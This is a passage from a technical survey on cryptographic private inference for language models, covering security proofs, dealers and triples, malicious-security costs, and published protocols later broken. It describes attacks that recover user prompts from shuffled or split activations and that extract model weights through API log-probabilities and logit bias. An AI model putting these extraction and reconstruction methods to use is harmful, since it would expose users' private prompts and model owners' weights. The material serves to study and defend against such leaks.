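For a whole model in the outsourced arrangement, the theorem assumes that at most one of the two servers is corrupt, that this server follows the protocol, that the preprocessing was done honestly, and that the servers use each piece of random material only once. Under these conditions, a simulator given only the corrupt server's own shares and the public description of the computation could have produced everything that server sees. Ma and colleagues work under these conditions. Gupta and colleagues do too, but the parties in their system, Sigma, are the user and the model owner, so the simulator for the user is also given the prompt and the answer.

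The condition on the number of corrupt servers has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the shares of a prompt or of the weights, and the weight shares may stay on the same machines for months. An intruder who copied one server's weight shares in January and the other's in March could add them to recover the weights. The servers can limit this risk by regularly adding fresh shares of zero to the stored weight shares, which changes both shares but not their sum. Gupta and colleagues' proof also assumes a static adversary, one that picks its server before the protocol starts.

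Lindell calls the semi-honest adversary very weak, since a party that merely chose its random numbers non-randomly might completely break some natural protocols. He considers semi-honest security sufficient where the parties essentially trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere. A provider that would rather not hold its users' data is in roughly that position.

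### Joining the layers

One pass through a language model involves a long sequence of matrix products, truncations, comparisons and lookups. A single simulator for the whole sequence would be very hard to check, so designers rely on a composition theorem. They first prove the overall protocol secure assuming that a trusted party carries out each step, taking in shares and handing back shares. They then prove separately that each real sub-protocol is as secure as having the trusted party perform that step. The theorem, which Lindell states for protocols that run one after another, guarantees that the overall protocol stays secure when the real sub-protocols replace the trusted party.

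Every layer in Sigma has masked inputs and outputs, so Gupta and colleagues can join the layers without further security argument. This approach fails if a system opens an unmasked intermediate value to save time, because the simulator would then need that value too. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier transformer system, THE-X, for revealing intermediate values in this way.

The sequential theorem does not by itself cover a server that processes many users' prompts at once. Lindell treats overlapping runs as an advanced topic and uses stronger definitions for them.

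Where a step is only computationally secure, an attacker has a tiny advantage in telling the real view from the simulated one, and the bound for the whole protocol is the sum of these advantages over all such steps. Butler and colleagues obtained a two-term bound of this form for one of their protocols. Private inference with a language model uses a very large number of keys, so each key needs a wide safety margin.

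### What stays visible

The simulator must produce the right number and sizes of messages, so it must be given the model's architecture, the dimensions of every matrix, the length of the prompt and the number of tokens generated. The servers also have this information, and the theorem does not protect it. As Lindell notes, input lengths always leak to some extent, as they do with ordinary encryption. Padding the prompt to a standard length hides its true length but requires extra computation.

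Ma and colleagues also list as public the number and bit-width of the comparisons and the size of each lookup. None of these depends on the masks. The theorem does not protect a company that wants to keep its model's design secret, such as an unusual number of layers. It also does not cover the timing of messages, which can leak information too.

Whoever receives the answer also learns anything that follows from it. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues) excludes two such attacks from its security definition: finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, and copying a model by querying it. The paper points out that secure computation alone cannot prevent either attack, and that neither matters when the model's owner receives the answers.

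The answer also comes from an approximate model, which rounds numbers and replaces the original functions with tables or polynomials. Joan Feigenbaum, Yuval Ishai and co-authors showed in 2001 that an approximation can reveal more than the exact function. For example, if someone may learn only the ReLU of a secret number, the exact answer is 0 for both −2 and −5. An approximation might return 0.002 and 0.005, which are accurate to within a hundredth but reveal the secret number. Feigenbaum and her co-authors therefore required that a simulator be able to produce the approximate answer from the exact answer alone.

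The definitions behind the transformer systems avoid this issue. In Sigma's proof, the imagined trusted party computes the same function as the protocol, including its tables and rounding. The theorem therefore shows that the user learns only the approximate model's output, but it doesn't compare that output with the original model's. Gupta et al. and Ma et al. check that their approximations preserve accuracy, but the ReLU example shows that accuracy is not enough.

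The practical risk is probably small, because no one sees the errors inside the model, only the final output. It would be largest if the user received every score at full precision, since the rounding errors in those scores depend on the weights. A system that returned only the chosen token would expose much less.

### Who learns what by joining forces

The table below applies to the outsourced arrangement with a dealer, where the weights are split between the servers and only the user receives the answer. It assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that the members of each coalition then pool the information they have.

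| Coalition | What it can combine | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| One server | One share of each value, and the masked values | Only the public sizes |
| Dealer alone | All masks and triples, but no messages | Nothing |
| Both servers | Both shares of every value | Prompt, weights, activations and answer |
| One server and the dealer | Masked values and their masks | Prompt, weights, activations and answer |
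| One server and the user | One set of shares, the prompt and the answer | About the weights, only what the answer reveals |
| One server and the model owner | One set of shares and the weights | About the prompt, only its length |

The results for the user and the model owner follow from the same kind of proof, except that the simulator also receives the colluding party's inputs and outputs. Knowing the prompt does not help a server unmask the weights, because only the dealer knows the mask.

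This separation disappears if one party takes on two roles. For example, a user who also acted as the dealer could recover the weights by colluding with either server.

A dealer who colludes with one server is as damaging as two colluding servers, because the protocol reveals the masked values to both servers. In the multiplication above, each server sees that x − a is 204. The dealer has a, which is 77, and 204 + 77 wraps to 25. Adding 119 and 140 in the same way gives the weight, 3. Using a dealer therefore raises the number of pairs of organisations that can break the scheme from one to three: the two servers, and the dealer with either of them.

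If the dealer keeps its random seeds and a server keeps its logs, anyone who later obtains both can read the prompts, even if the dealer and the server did not cooperate while the model ran. A faulty random number generator at the dealer could cause similar damage, since a server that could predict the masks could remove them.

### Doing without the dealer

The servers can produce Beaver triples themselves. Each draws its own shares of a and b, and they then compute shares of c = ab, which includes the cross terms a₀b₁ and a₁b₀.

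One solution is oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. Suppose the first server holds a bit a and the second holds a bit b. The first server draws a random bit u and offers the messages u and u + a, modulo 2. The second server takes the first message if b is 0 and the second if b is 1, so it receives u + ab. This value and the first server's u are shares of the product ab. For 64-bit numbers, the servers can repeat a version of this for each bit of one factor, which takes 64 transfers per cross term.

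Oblivious transfer replaces trust in a dealer with a mathematical assumption. In the protocol that Butler and colleagues checked, the receiver's choice stays hidden even from a sender with unlimited computing power. The message the receiver didn't choose stays hidden only if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. The assumption is that, for a number g in certain groups, no efficient program given gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group.

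Homomorphic encryption is another way to compute the cross terms. The first server encrypts a₀ and sends it to the second, which multiplies the encrypted number by b₁, adds a random number and returns the result. The first server decrypts it, and the two then hold shares of a₀b₁. Nawaz and colleagues describe this as the typical way to generate triples for two-server inference. The second server's view contains an encryption of a₀, so the secrecy of the triple depends on the strength of the encryption.

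Neither method directly produces keys for function secret sharing. To generate those without a dealer, the servers have to run the key-generation program as a secure computation, with one round for each level of the key's tree (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*). The servers can process many keys in the same rounds, but they must still do the work for each one. This is a serious obstacle for systems like Sigma, which rely on enormous numbers of these keys for their speed at inference time.

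For this part of the work, Nawaz and colleagues use trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor meant to keep their contents from the machine's operator. Their system, Otak, runs on two cloud providers and splits both the model weights and the inputs into shares. In the simpler version, each server has one trusted execution environment, which generates the function-secret-sharing keys. Ordinary machines do everything else, including generating the triples with homomorphic secret sharing, a relative of homomorphic encryption. The code inside the trusted hardware runs only during preprocessing and comes to fewer than 1,300 lines. Earlier systems that relied on such hardware had at least 14 times as much code inside it.

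In this version the trusted hardware is effectively the dealer, and it sits in the operator's building. An operator who could read its contents would have both the masks and the masked values. Nawaz and colleagues list ways in which such hardware has leaked or could leak, including software bugs, power measurements, taps on the memory connection and a back door added by the manufacturer.

Otak's stronger version gives each server three environments from three different vendors, which generate the keys jointly through a three-party protocol. It stays secure against a semi-honest attacker who controls one server's ordinary machines and also one vendor's hardware at both providers. This assumes that no attacker breaks two vendors' products at once, which is much easier to accept than trust in a single chip. The tests of Otak covered image and speech recognition models, not transformers, whose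 non-linear functions are more demanding.

### Unconditional and computational secrecy

An additive share made with true randomness hides its secret unconditionally, and so does a masked value. The Beaver step does too if the dealer's numbers are truly random. Other parts of a working system rely on certain problems being too hard to solve in practice.

The small table of shared outputs in the previous section was unconditionally secure, but practical systems instead use compressed function-secret-sharing keys, which rely on expanding short random seeds. Sigma expands 127-bit seeds with the encryption standard AES-128. A server with unlimited computing power could try every seed that the other server might hold, find the one that fits its own key, and recover the mask and the value it hides. Sigma's overall guarantee is therefore computational, even though each masked value is perfectly random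 on its own. For inputs of 7 bits or fewer, one of Sigma's basic key types is a full table and needs no expansion.

Privacy also depends on the encryption of the user's connections to the two servers. An eavesdropper who recorded both connections and later broke their encryption would have both shares of the prompt.

Dealer-free preprocessing based on homomorphic encryption mostly relies on the hardness of Ring-LWE, the problem of recovering a secret from noisy polynomial equations. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of this problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer.

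According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to the power poly(k)·log n, where n is the degree of the polynomials and k, the rank, is the number of polynomial components. The panel estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG also mentions a separate, slightly subexponential attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers.

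The lattice results do not affect additive shares or keys built from AES, which do not use lattices. They are relevant to homomorphic encryption, possibly more than to the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. Homomorphic encryption commonly uses degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands.

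The rank also matters. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson notes that the computation required grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this dependence on rank. Ring-LWE has low rank, so this protects it less. But CIRG's estimate of the computation required covers only the standards, and Ryan stresses that other parameters, such as the size of the noise, strongly influence whether an attack works.

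The results therefore give no reason to distrust dealer-free preprocessing today, but they weaken the case that it will withstand future quantum computers. This matters for prompts that must stay secret for decades, because a server could store the encrypted preprocessing messages now and decrypt them later. Switching to oblivious transfer based on Diffie–Hellman would make this problem worse, because a large quantum computer would break Diffie–Hellman with Shor's algorithm, using far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs.

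### Servers that break the rules

Everything so far assumes that the servers run the correct program. A server that departs from it can spoil the answer. If it adds 5 to its share of a result, the sum is off by 5, and the user cannot tell because every number in the ring is a valid share.

Deviating from the protocol can also threaten secrecy. Xue and colleagues describe how a malicious host could make a server reuse one-time masks, which exposes differences between secrets. The host could also introduce errors that cause a visible failure only for some secrets, so whether a failure occurs reveals information about the secret.

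Designers often defend semi-honest protocols by arguing that a reputable company would not risk being caught cheating. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) tested this argument for training, where the servers build a model from other people's secret-shared data. The attacker controls a computing party and can only add errors to multiplication results, without seeing the values. Nearly all semi-honest protocols allow such errors, and they are enough to manipulate comparisons and activation functions, and through them the training process. The attacks damaged the resulting models in targeted ways and recovered exact training examples, with essentially no risk of detection.

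These experiments simulated the errors in unencrypted training of logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. They undermine the idea that cheating would be noticed, but they do not show that a server can read a prompt during inference, when the model is fixed and only the user sees the output. For inference, Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Lehmkuhl and colleagues in which a user acting as one of the two computing parties stole the model's weights by deviating from a semi-honest protocol. The coalition table's entry for a server and a user therefore holds only while both follow the protocol.

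The definition of security against malicious parties compares the real protocol with an ideal one in which both parties send their inputs to an incorruptible third party. In Lindell's account, the ideal protocol lets a cheating party replace its own input, see its output first and then stop the other party from receiving any output. A protocol that meets this definition guarantees secrecy and the correctness of any result it produces. It does not guarantee that the model owner supplied the weights it advertised, because even the ideal protocol allows a cheating party to replace its input.

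Protocols usually enforce honest behaviour with authentication tags. The servers hold shares of each secret x and of its tag Δ·x, where Δ is a secret key that neither server knows. To avoid detection, a server that adds an error ε to x would have to add Δ·ε to the tag, and it can only guess that number. Xue and colleagues compute modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 with three tags per value. They bound the chance that any error goes undetected over 2³² batches of checks at about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

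Tags detect cheating less reliably in the rings that most inference systems use. In the 8-bit ring, an error of 128 changes the tag by 0 if Δ is even and by 128 if Δ is odd, so a cheating server would guess the change to the tag correctly half the time. Designs that keep these rings compute the tags in a larger one, which makes the tags longer.

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of protection to inference with function secret sharing. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes SHARK as the state of the art for two parties and proposes a comparison method with smaller keys. SHARK keeps the dealer, who must now supply authenticated keys, so a dishonest dealer is as dangerous as before.

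Xue and colleagues estimated the overhead by modeling the performance of a protocol like SHARK running BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million weights.

| Cost per BERT-Base inference | Semi-honest | Malicious, SHARK-like |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing material | 17.1 GB | 37.6 GB |
| Time on a local network, including delivery of that material | 18.8 s | 43.9 s |

Delivering the preprocessing material takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds. A service that delivered it in advance would need only about 6 seconds after the prompt arrived, but it would still have to generate, send and store more than twice as much material for every query.

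Xue and colleagues propose avoiding the delivery by placing a trusted module next to each server's graphics processor. The module generates the authenticated material locally and checks the processor's work. In their model, this reduces BERT-Base inference to 3.8 seconds with malicious security. However, the modules see the inputs, so the prompt's secrecy depends on hardware inside each operator's own machines.

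## Published protocols that later analysis showed to leak

A simulation proof protects users only if the proof is correct and the software matches the protocol. Researchers have found published systems with incorrect proofs and others with software that doesn't match the protocol. They have also recovered prompts and weights from a group of faster systems that reveal some of the model's activations to one party instead of keeping everything in shares.

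### Truncation without messages

The truncation method that Mohassel and Zhang introduced in *SecureML*, and that CrypTen also uses, has a weakness that affects many systems. The method adds very little overhead because it needs no communication and no preprocessing material.

Suppose the servers hold 25 as the shares 200 and 81, modulo 256, and want to drop the lowest two bits. The first server shifts 200 to get 50. The second negates 81 to get 175, shifts that to 43, and negates the result to get 213. The new shares add up to 263, which wraps to 7. The exact quotient is 6.25, so both 6 and 7 are acceptable.

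The method fails when the first server's share is smaller than the secret. If the shares of 25 are 10 and 15, the servers end up with 2 and 196. These add to 198, which stands for −58, so the result is off by 64. For 25, this happens in 25 of the 256 possible draws. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, gives the general rule that in an n-bit ring, a positive number x fails in x of the 2ⁿ draws, and the error is 2ⁿ⁻ᶠ when the servers drop f bits.

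A larger ring makes failures rare, but a language model truncates many numbers. In a 64-bit ring with 16 fractional bits, a product equal to 1 has the value 2³² before truncation, so truncating it fails with a probability of about one in 4.3 billion. The weight-matrix multiplications in GPT-2's blocks produce about 10.6 million products to truncate for a 128-token prompt. Roughly one prompt in 400 would have a large error if every product were about 1, and roughly one in five would if every product were about 100. Each failure shifts a number by about 4.3 billion after decoding, which could easily ruin the answer.

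More fractional bits make the problem much worse. In a 2025 AAAI paper, Zhou and colleagues examined Piranha, a platform that runs two-, three- and four-server protocols on graphics processors. Piranha's designers recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring. A product then has 52 fractional bits and, with its whole-number part, can fill 62 of the 64 bits. Truncation should therefore fail constantly, yet the published accuracy was good.

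Piranha uses a variant in which the servers open the value under a random mask and then shift the opened number. This variant fails as often as the local method, but the failures did not appear in Piranha because its code used the constant 2²⁶ where the protocol calls for a random mask. Zhou and colleagues restored the random masks and reran the two-server version on four image classifiers.

| Model and images | Accuracy, constant mask | Accuracy, random mask | Accuracy, random mask, truncating before multiplying |
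|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 12.74% | 69.62% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 88.31% | 10.60% | 88.29% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 26.39% | 0.45% | 26.35% |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 54.89% | 0.43% | 54.92% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, so the results with random masks are close to chance. The last column shows results with the proposed remedy, which lowers the precision of both factors before multiplication so that the product stays small relative to the ring size.

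The constant mask also removes the privacy, because anyone who knows the constant can subtract it from an opened value and read the secret. The shortcut was meant only to simplify the implementation, but the good accuracy figures came from runs that used it and therefore protected nothing. A private run at the recommended settings would have given nearly useless answers.

### A mismatch with the security definition

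Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference*, reported a hidden security issue in many probabilistic truncation protocols, the family that includes the *SecureML* method. The issue comes from ordinary rounding, such as 6.25 to 6 or 7, and would remain even if the large errors never occurred.

The security definition uses an imaginary trusted party that truncates the number for the servers. In *Is MPC Secure?*, Lin, Du and colleagues specify that this party rounds up with a probability equal to the dropped fraction, then splits the result into fresh random shares. For 25, it would return 7 a quarter of the time and 6 otherwise, whatever shares the servers held beforehand. In the real protocol, the old shares determine the rounding, so when the first server holds 200, the result for 25 is always 7.

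Suppose the first server already knows that the secret is 25. It can then work out that the second server held 81 before truncation and now holds 213. If a trusted party had done the truncation, the first server could only have narrowed the second server's new share to two neighbouring numbers. A simulator must produce a view for the first server that fits the second server's output. It cannot do so here, because the trusted party's rounding is independent of the first server's share, while the real protocol's rounding depends on it.

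This is a gap in the proof. Lin and colleagues describe the method as insecure in specific cases, but they report no input recovered through it. In the example, the server learns only how a number it already knew was rounded. The local step alone also cannot give a server new information, because the server receives no message during it.

The gap still matters because designers prove a whole model secure using the composition theorem, which requires each step to match its trusted-party version. Local truncation does not match, so the theorem does not cover systems that use it. Gupta and colleagues write that CrypTen therefore fails to provide standard two-party security, and they name several other systems with the same fault. Sigma instead truncates exactly, which takes more work than a local shift but up to 30 times less than the previous exact method.

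Manuel Santos, Dimitris Mouris and co-authors defended probabilistic truncation against the claim that it is insecure in their 2024 paper on Curl, a system with a programming model similar to CrypTen's. They proved the method secure in the stand-alone model, which considers one run of a protocol in isolation. Another approach is to weaken the security definition so that the trusted party rounds exactly as the protocol does. The designers must then show that every later step remains secure with this weaker truncation. The developers of MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose framework for secure computation, kept the method for its speed and added explicit warnings for users.

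### Helpers that learned the secret

Comparisons take a lot of computation and communication for two servers that have no dealer, so some designs add a third server to help. Unlike a dealer, this server receives messages computed from the prompt, so the prompt's privacy depends on how well the other two servers disguise those messages. Analysts have broken two published designs of this kind.

The first appeared at the ESORICS conference in 2020, and its designers claimed it was secure against one semi-honest or malicious party. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Inference*, showed that the assisting server learns the signs of the input data. Each sign is only one bit, but a neural network tests the signs of thousands of values that all depend on the same image. In every experiment they ran, on handwritten digits, small photographs and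 faces, the framework disclosed the owner's private data, whether the activation function was ReLU or sigmoid. They also demonstrated possible countermeasures.

The second design is *Bicoptor*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), a family of protocols for non-linear functions. Its central test finds the sign of a hidden number in two rounds, without preprocessing, by repeatedly applying the *SecureML* truncation. The two main servers multiply their results by random factors, shuffle them and send them to the assisting server, which checks whether any of the numbers is zero. The designers claimed that no single party could break the secrecy of the input.

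Xu, Li and Hu disproved this claim in *Breaking Bicoptor from S&P 2023 Based on Practical Secret Recovery Attack*. The random factors disguised each number but left a relation between its two shares that the assisting server could use to recover the number, while following the protocol and colluding with nobody. In 10,000 test runs at Bicoptor's own settings, a 64-bit ring and 13-bit values, the server recovered the hidden number every time, in less than a second on average on a personal computer. With 26-bit values it succeeded in 99.78% of the runs.

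The other functions in the family use the sign test, so they leak too. The assisting server can recover the input and output of every ReLU. When the servers compute the larger of two numbers, the assisting server learns the difference between the numbers but not the numbers themselves.

Bicoptor's designers announced a revised version in September 2023. Xu and colleagues say that their attacks do not apply directly to this version and that its security needs a separate analysis. The AAAI paper on truncation, which has the same lead author as *Bicoptor*, contains a similar revision that replaces the probabilistic truncation with an exact one in a smaller ring. The paper presents this change as a way to reduce errors and traffic.

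Neither break applies to a system with two servers and a dealer, because no third party receives disguised activations there. The truncation problems do apply, since they arise from how the two servers handle their own shares.

### Testing software for leaks

Programmers can also introduce a leak when they implement a protocol whose proof is sound. Lin and colleagues built a tool called MPCGuard that finds such mistakes automatically by testing the simulation definition experimentally. The tool chooses two secrets, runs the software thousands of times on fresh shares of each, and records everything that one party sees. It then trains a small neural network to identify which secret was used from these records, and a second network to do the same from only the inputs and outputs that the party is entitled to see. If the first network does clearly better, the software is leaking.

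The tests covered five basic operations in three frameworks: Facebook's CrypTen; TF-Encrypted, whose main developers include Alibaba; and MP-SPDZ. The frameworks offer these operations with additive shares and with a three-party scheme in which each party holds two of three shares, except that TF-Encrypted has no zero test for additive shares. Twelve of the 29 implementations leaked.

| Framework | Leaks with additive shares | Leaks with three-party shares |
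|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | Multiplication, sign test, zero test, truncation | Multiplication, sign test, zero test |
| TF-Encrypted | Truncation | Sign test, zero test, truncation |
| MP-SPDZ | Truncation | None found |

All 12 findings have been confirmed, and two were added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The leak in MP-SPDZ comes from the design of *SecureML*, because MP-SPDZ's programmers implemented the published method faithfully.

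In CrypTen's additive multiplication, the first party generated the Beaver triples alone. It therefore knew the masks on the numbers that the servers opened, as if it had colluded with the dealer, and could recover the secret values. The fix was to have a trusted third party generate the triples. CrypTen's three-party multiplication omitted a masking step, which let one party reconstruct a raw input if it knew the shares of the other factor.

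In TF-Encrypted, a wrong variable type in the random number generator made it return the same values every time under certain settings, which exposed some bits of the input. An ordinary test would miss this bug because the program still computes the right answer.

A leak reported by MPCGuard is strong evidence of a real one, since Lin and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm at about 0.003% per comparison. Finding no leak is much weaker evidence of safety, especially for a system as large as a language model. When they padded the records of the 12 leaking programs with random data to ten times their original length, the tool found only 7 of the leaks. It also has trouble with weak random number generators, whose output looks random to a neural network even though an expert could predict it. The tests covered only single operations, not a complete transformer.

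Bates and Near (2024), in *DT-SIM*, took a similar approach with decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier. They generated 500 random protocols, excluding any that a very weak test could already show to be insecure. Their tool classed all 500 as insecure after training on at most 4,000 runs at a time. This is a modest result because a random protocol is very unlikely to be secure.

In their second experiment, they planted four kinds of bug in two standard ways of computing on shared bits, one based on oblivious transfer and the other on Beaver triples. The tool found biased random numbers in the sharing step in nearly all cases. It caught most biased multiplications in the protocols based on oblivious transfer but did poorly with those based on Beaver triples, where exploiting the leak takes several steps of calculation. This weakness matters for two-server inference, which relies heavily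 on Beaver triples.

### Systems that reveal shuffled activations

Other designers have deliberately given up some secrecy for speed. Non-linear functions account for 75% to 90% of the delay in private inference, according to studies cited in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A system can avoid most of this work by revealing the activations to the user's machine, which computes GELU or softmax in plaintext and splits the results into shares again. The exchange takes two rounds, however complicated the function is, and papers on such systems report speedups of tens of times.

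The user then sees what goes into each weight matrix and what comes out, and can solve for the weights. Designers first tried to prevent this by limiting the number of queries, but this was not enough. Later systems shuffle the activations before revealing them. GELU acts on each number separately, so the order doesn't affect the calculation. Softmax and normalisation combine the numbers in a row, so the system can shuffle only within each row. Afterwards, the parties restore the original order on their shares.

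PermLLM (Fei Zheng and co-authors, 2024) is a two-party system of this kind. It uses secret sharing and homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and a secret random permutation for the non-linear ones. It ran ChatGLM-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights, at around three seconds per token over a network with a 10-millisecond round trip.

Protocol designers argued that shuffling is safe because there are too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one. A list of 100 numbers has 100! orders, or about 10¹⁵⁷, and the lists inside a transformer are longer. The designers also measured very little correlation between the original and the shuffled activations, and found that existing attacks failed on the shuffled ones.

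This argument is much weaker than the one for additive shares. A share of 81 is equally likely for every possible secret, so it rules nothing out. Shuffling a list hides the position of each number but leaves the numbers themselves visible. If the shuffled list contains 7, −25 and 3, so did the original, and a given model produces that combination for very few prompts. The 100! possible orderings make blind guessing hard, but an attacker who knows something about the model does not have to guess blindly.

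Rahul Thomas and co-authors demonstrated this in *Hidden No More* (ICML 2025). They recovered prompts with nearly perfect accuracy from the activations between blocks of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The attack remained effective against shuffling and added noise. It assumes the open-weights setting, in which the party that sees the activations also has the model's weights, as is normal when a hosting company runs a publicly released model.

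The same paper proposes a replacement, Cascade, which divides the prompt's tokens among several machines so each sees activations for only some of them. Cascade resisted the new attack as well as earlier ones, including attacks that train a model to reconstruct the text, and it runs far faster than cryptographic systems. In a later paper on the scheme, Thomas and co-authors state that it trades cryptographic guarantees for performance. Its security therefore rests on the failure of the attacks they tried, and the designers of the shuffling schemes had relied on the same kind of evidence. Cascade protects the prompt but not the weights, so it would not suit a company with a proprietary model.

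### Weight and prompt recovery in 2026

*Hidden No More* showed that shuffling fails to protect the user's prompt, and Li, Wang and colleagues showed that it also fails to protect the model owner's weights. Their attacker is a user who follows the protocol, chooses prompts freely, and receives the shuffled activations from every layer along with the final probabilities. With queries costing about one dollar, they recovered weights from two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The recovered weights differed from the originals by only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the L1 norm, a measure based on absolute differences.

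The attacker never learns the true order of the activations, so the rows and columns of the recovered matrices are in a different order from the originals. The matrices still perform the same calculation, and a competitor could use them to study the model or as a starting point for a copy.

The attack depends on the rounding errors of probabilistic truncation, which are one unit in the last bit and make the activations differ slightly from one run to the next. In a system that reveals activations, these errors gave the attacker useful information. Most designers dismiss them as harmless, which is true only of their effect on accuracy.

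In split inference, the user's device runs the first few blocks of the model and sends the resulting activations, unshuffled, to a server that runs the rest. Supporters present this as a privacy measure because the text never leaves the device. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested split inference against a server that follows the protocol and knows all the weights, including those on the user's device. They used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights and four Falcon models with 1 to 10 billion.

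| Models | Prompts | Precision of recovered text | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | General questions (AlpacaEval) | 99.8–100% | 98.5–99.8% |
| Qwen3 | Medical consultations (iCliniq) | 99.8–100% | 98.5–99.9% |
| Falcon | General questions (AlpacaEval) | 95.7–99.3% | 92.3–99.1% |
| Falcon | Medical consultations (iCliniq) | 96.8–99.2% | 92.1–99.1% |

The medical prompts averaged 112 tokens, so the server recovered whole consultations almost word for word. Larger models offered no more protection than smaller ones. Common defences, such as adding random noise or setting some activations to zero, did not prevent accurate reconstruction.

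A proof by Nikolaou and co-authors, which Fan and colleagues cite, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts produce different activations. The activations therefore determine the prompt, so the prompt is protected only if it is hard to compute from them. The experiments suggest that this computation is easy for a server that has the weights.

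Fan and colleagues propose a defence, PriPert, which adds noise chosen to disrupt reconstruction as much as possible while changing the model's answer as little as possible. It did considerably better than the usual defences. Like Cascade, however, it has been tested against known attacks but not proven secure. Das and colleagues, whose review mentions both of the 2026 attacks, advise owners who need to keep their weights private to avoid split and statistical schemes that reveal those weights.

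### How far the findings reach fully shared protocols

The attacks on shuffled and split systems all start from real activations. In a protocol that keeps every value in shares, a server sees only random shares and freshly masked values. If the same prompt runs twice, the server sees unrelated numbers, so it has nothing to match against the model, even if the weights are public. These attacks therefore do not work against such a protocol, but they show what would happen if a designer revealed a layer's activations to save time.

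The errors in proofs and software are a more direct warning, because a fully shared system can contain the same kinds of mistake. Bicoptor and the ESORICS framework had both passed peer review with claims of security, and CrypTen, which produced faulty triples, was widely used. None of the work above recovers a prompt or a weight from a two-server protocol with exact truncation, honestly generated triples and properly random masks. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the leak-testing tools have covered only basic operations and most of the experiments on broken protocols used image classifiers.

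The findings also affect how far published speed and accuracy figures can be trusted. A system that truncates locally skips a step that adds to an exact protocol's running time, and a system tested with constant masks may not work at all once the masks are random.

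## Experiments on what the answers give away

Secret sharing hides the computation from the servers, but the user must still receive a correct answer, which depends on the weights. In the earlier example, the servers multiplied 25 by 3 and returned 75 without learning any of these numbers. A user who supplied the 25 could divide 75 by 25 to find that the weight is 3. The security proof allows this because the simulator for the user's view also receives the answer.

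A language model has too many weights, with too many non-linear functions between them, for a user to recover them by simple division. But every answer rules out some possible weights, and users can choose their prompts and ask again. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) sorts extraction attacks by whether they target the model's abilities, its training data, or the prompts that make it work. These attacks need only what a user normally receives, so splitting the weights between two servers does not stop them.

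### Weights from scores

The first precise result against commercial language models, from 2024, concerns the final layer, which turns a short list of activations into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, 768 activations become 50,257 scores, so the scores cannot vary independently. If there were only one activation, one prompt might give three tokens the scores 2, 4 and 6, and another might give them 3, 6 and 9. Both are multiples of (1, 2, 3), which is the weight matrix except for an unknown scale. With 768 activations, the scores determine the matrix up to multiplication by an unknown 768 × 768 matrix.

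Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this structure to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 in queries. They also found the length of the activation list, called the model's width, for three more models, including two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full final layers of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI approved the experiments and confirmed the widths.

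These services returned log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities computed from the scores) for the most likely tokens. They also accepted a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. The attack also worked with the bias alone, but needed about 15 times as many queries per score. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

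They knew of no commercial service that returned every score, so they treated that case as a teaching example. The simplest two-server system, however, finishes by sending all the scores to the user. It would hide the weights from its operators but give users more information about those weights than the commercial services of 2024 did. The servers can avoid this by choosing the token while the scores are still split into shares, but that takes much more work.

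Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested tighter interfaces in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They report that most providers now return only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer accept a bias. From these log-probabilities and response times, they estimated the width of 32 open models with an average error of 23%. For models with more than 3 billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by up to 53% on average. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, and it doesn't recover any weights. Two-server systems usually treat the architecture as public, so the method reveals little that they promise to hide.

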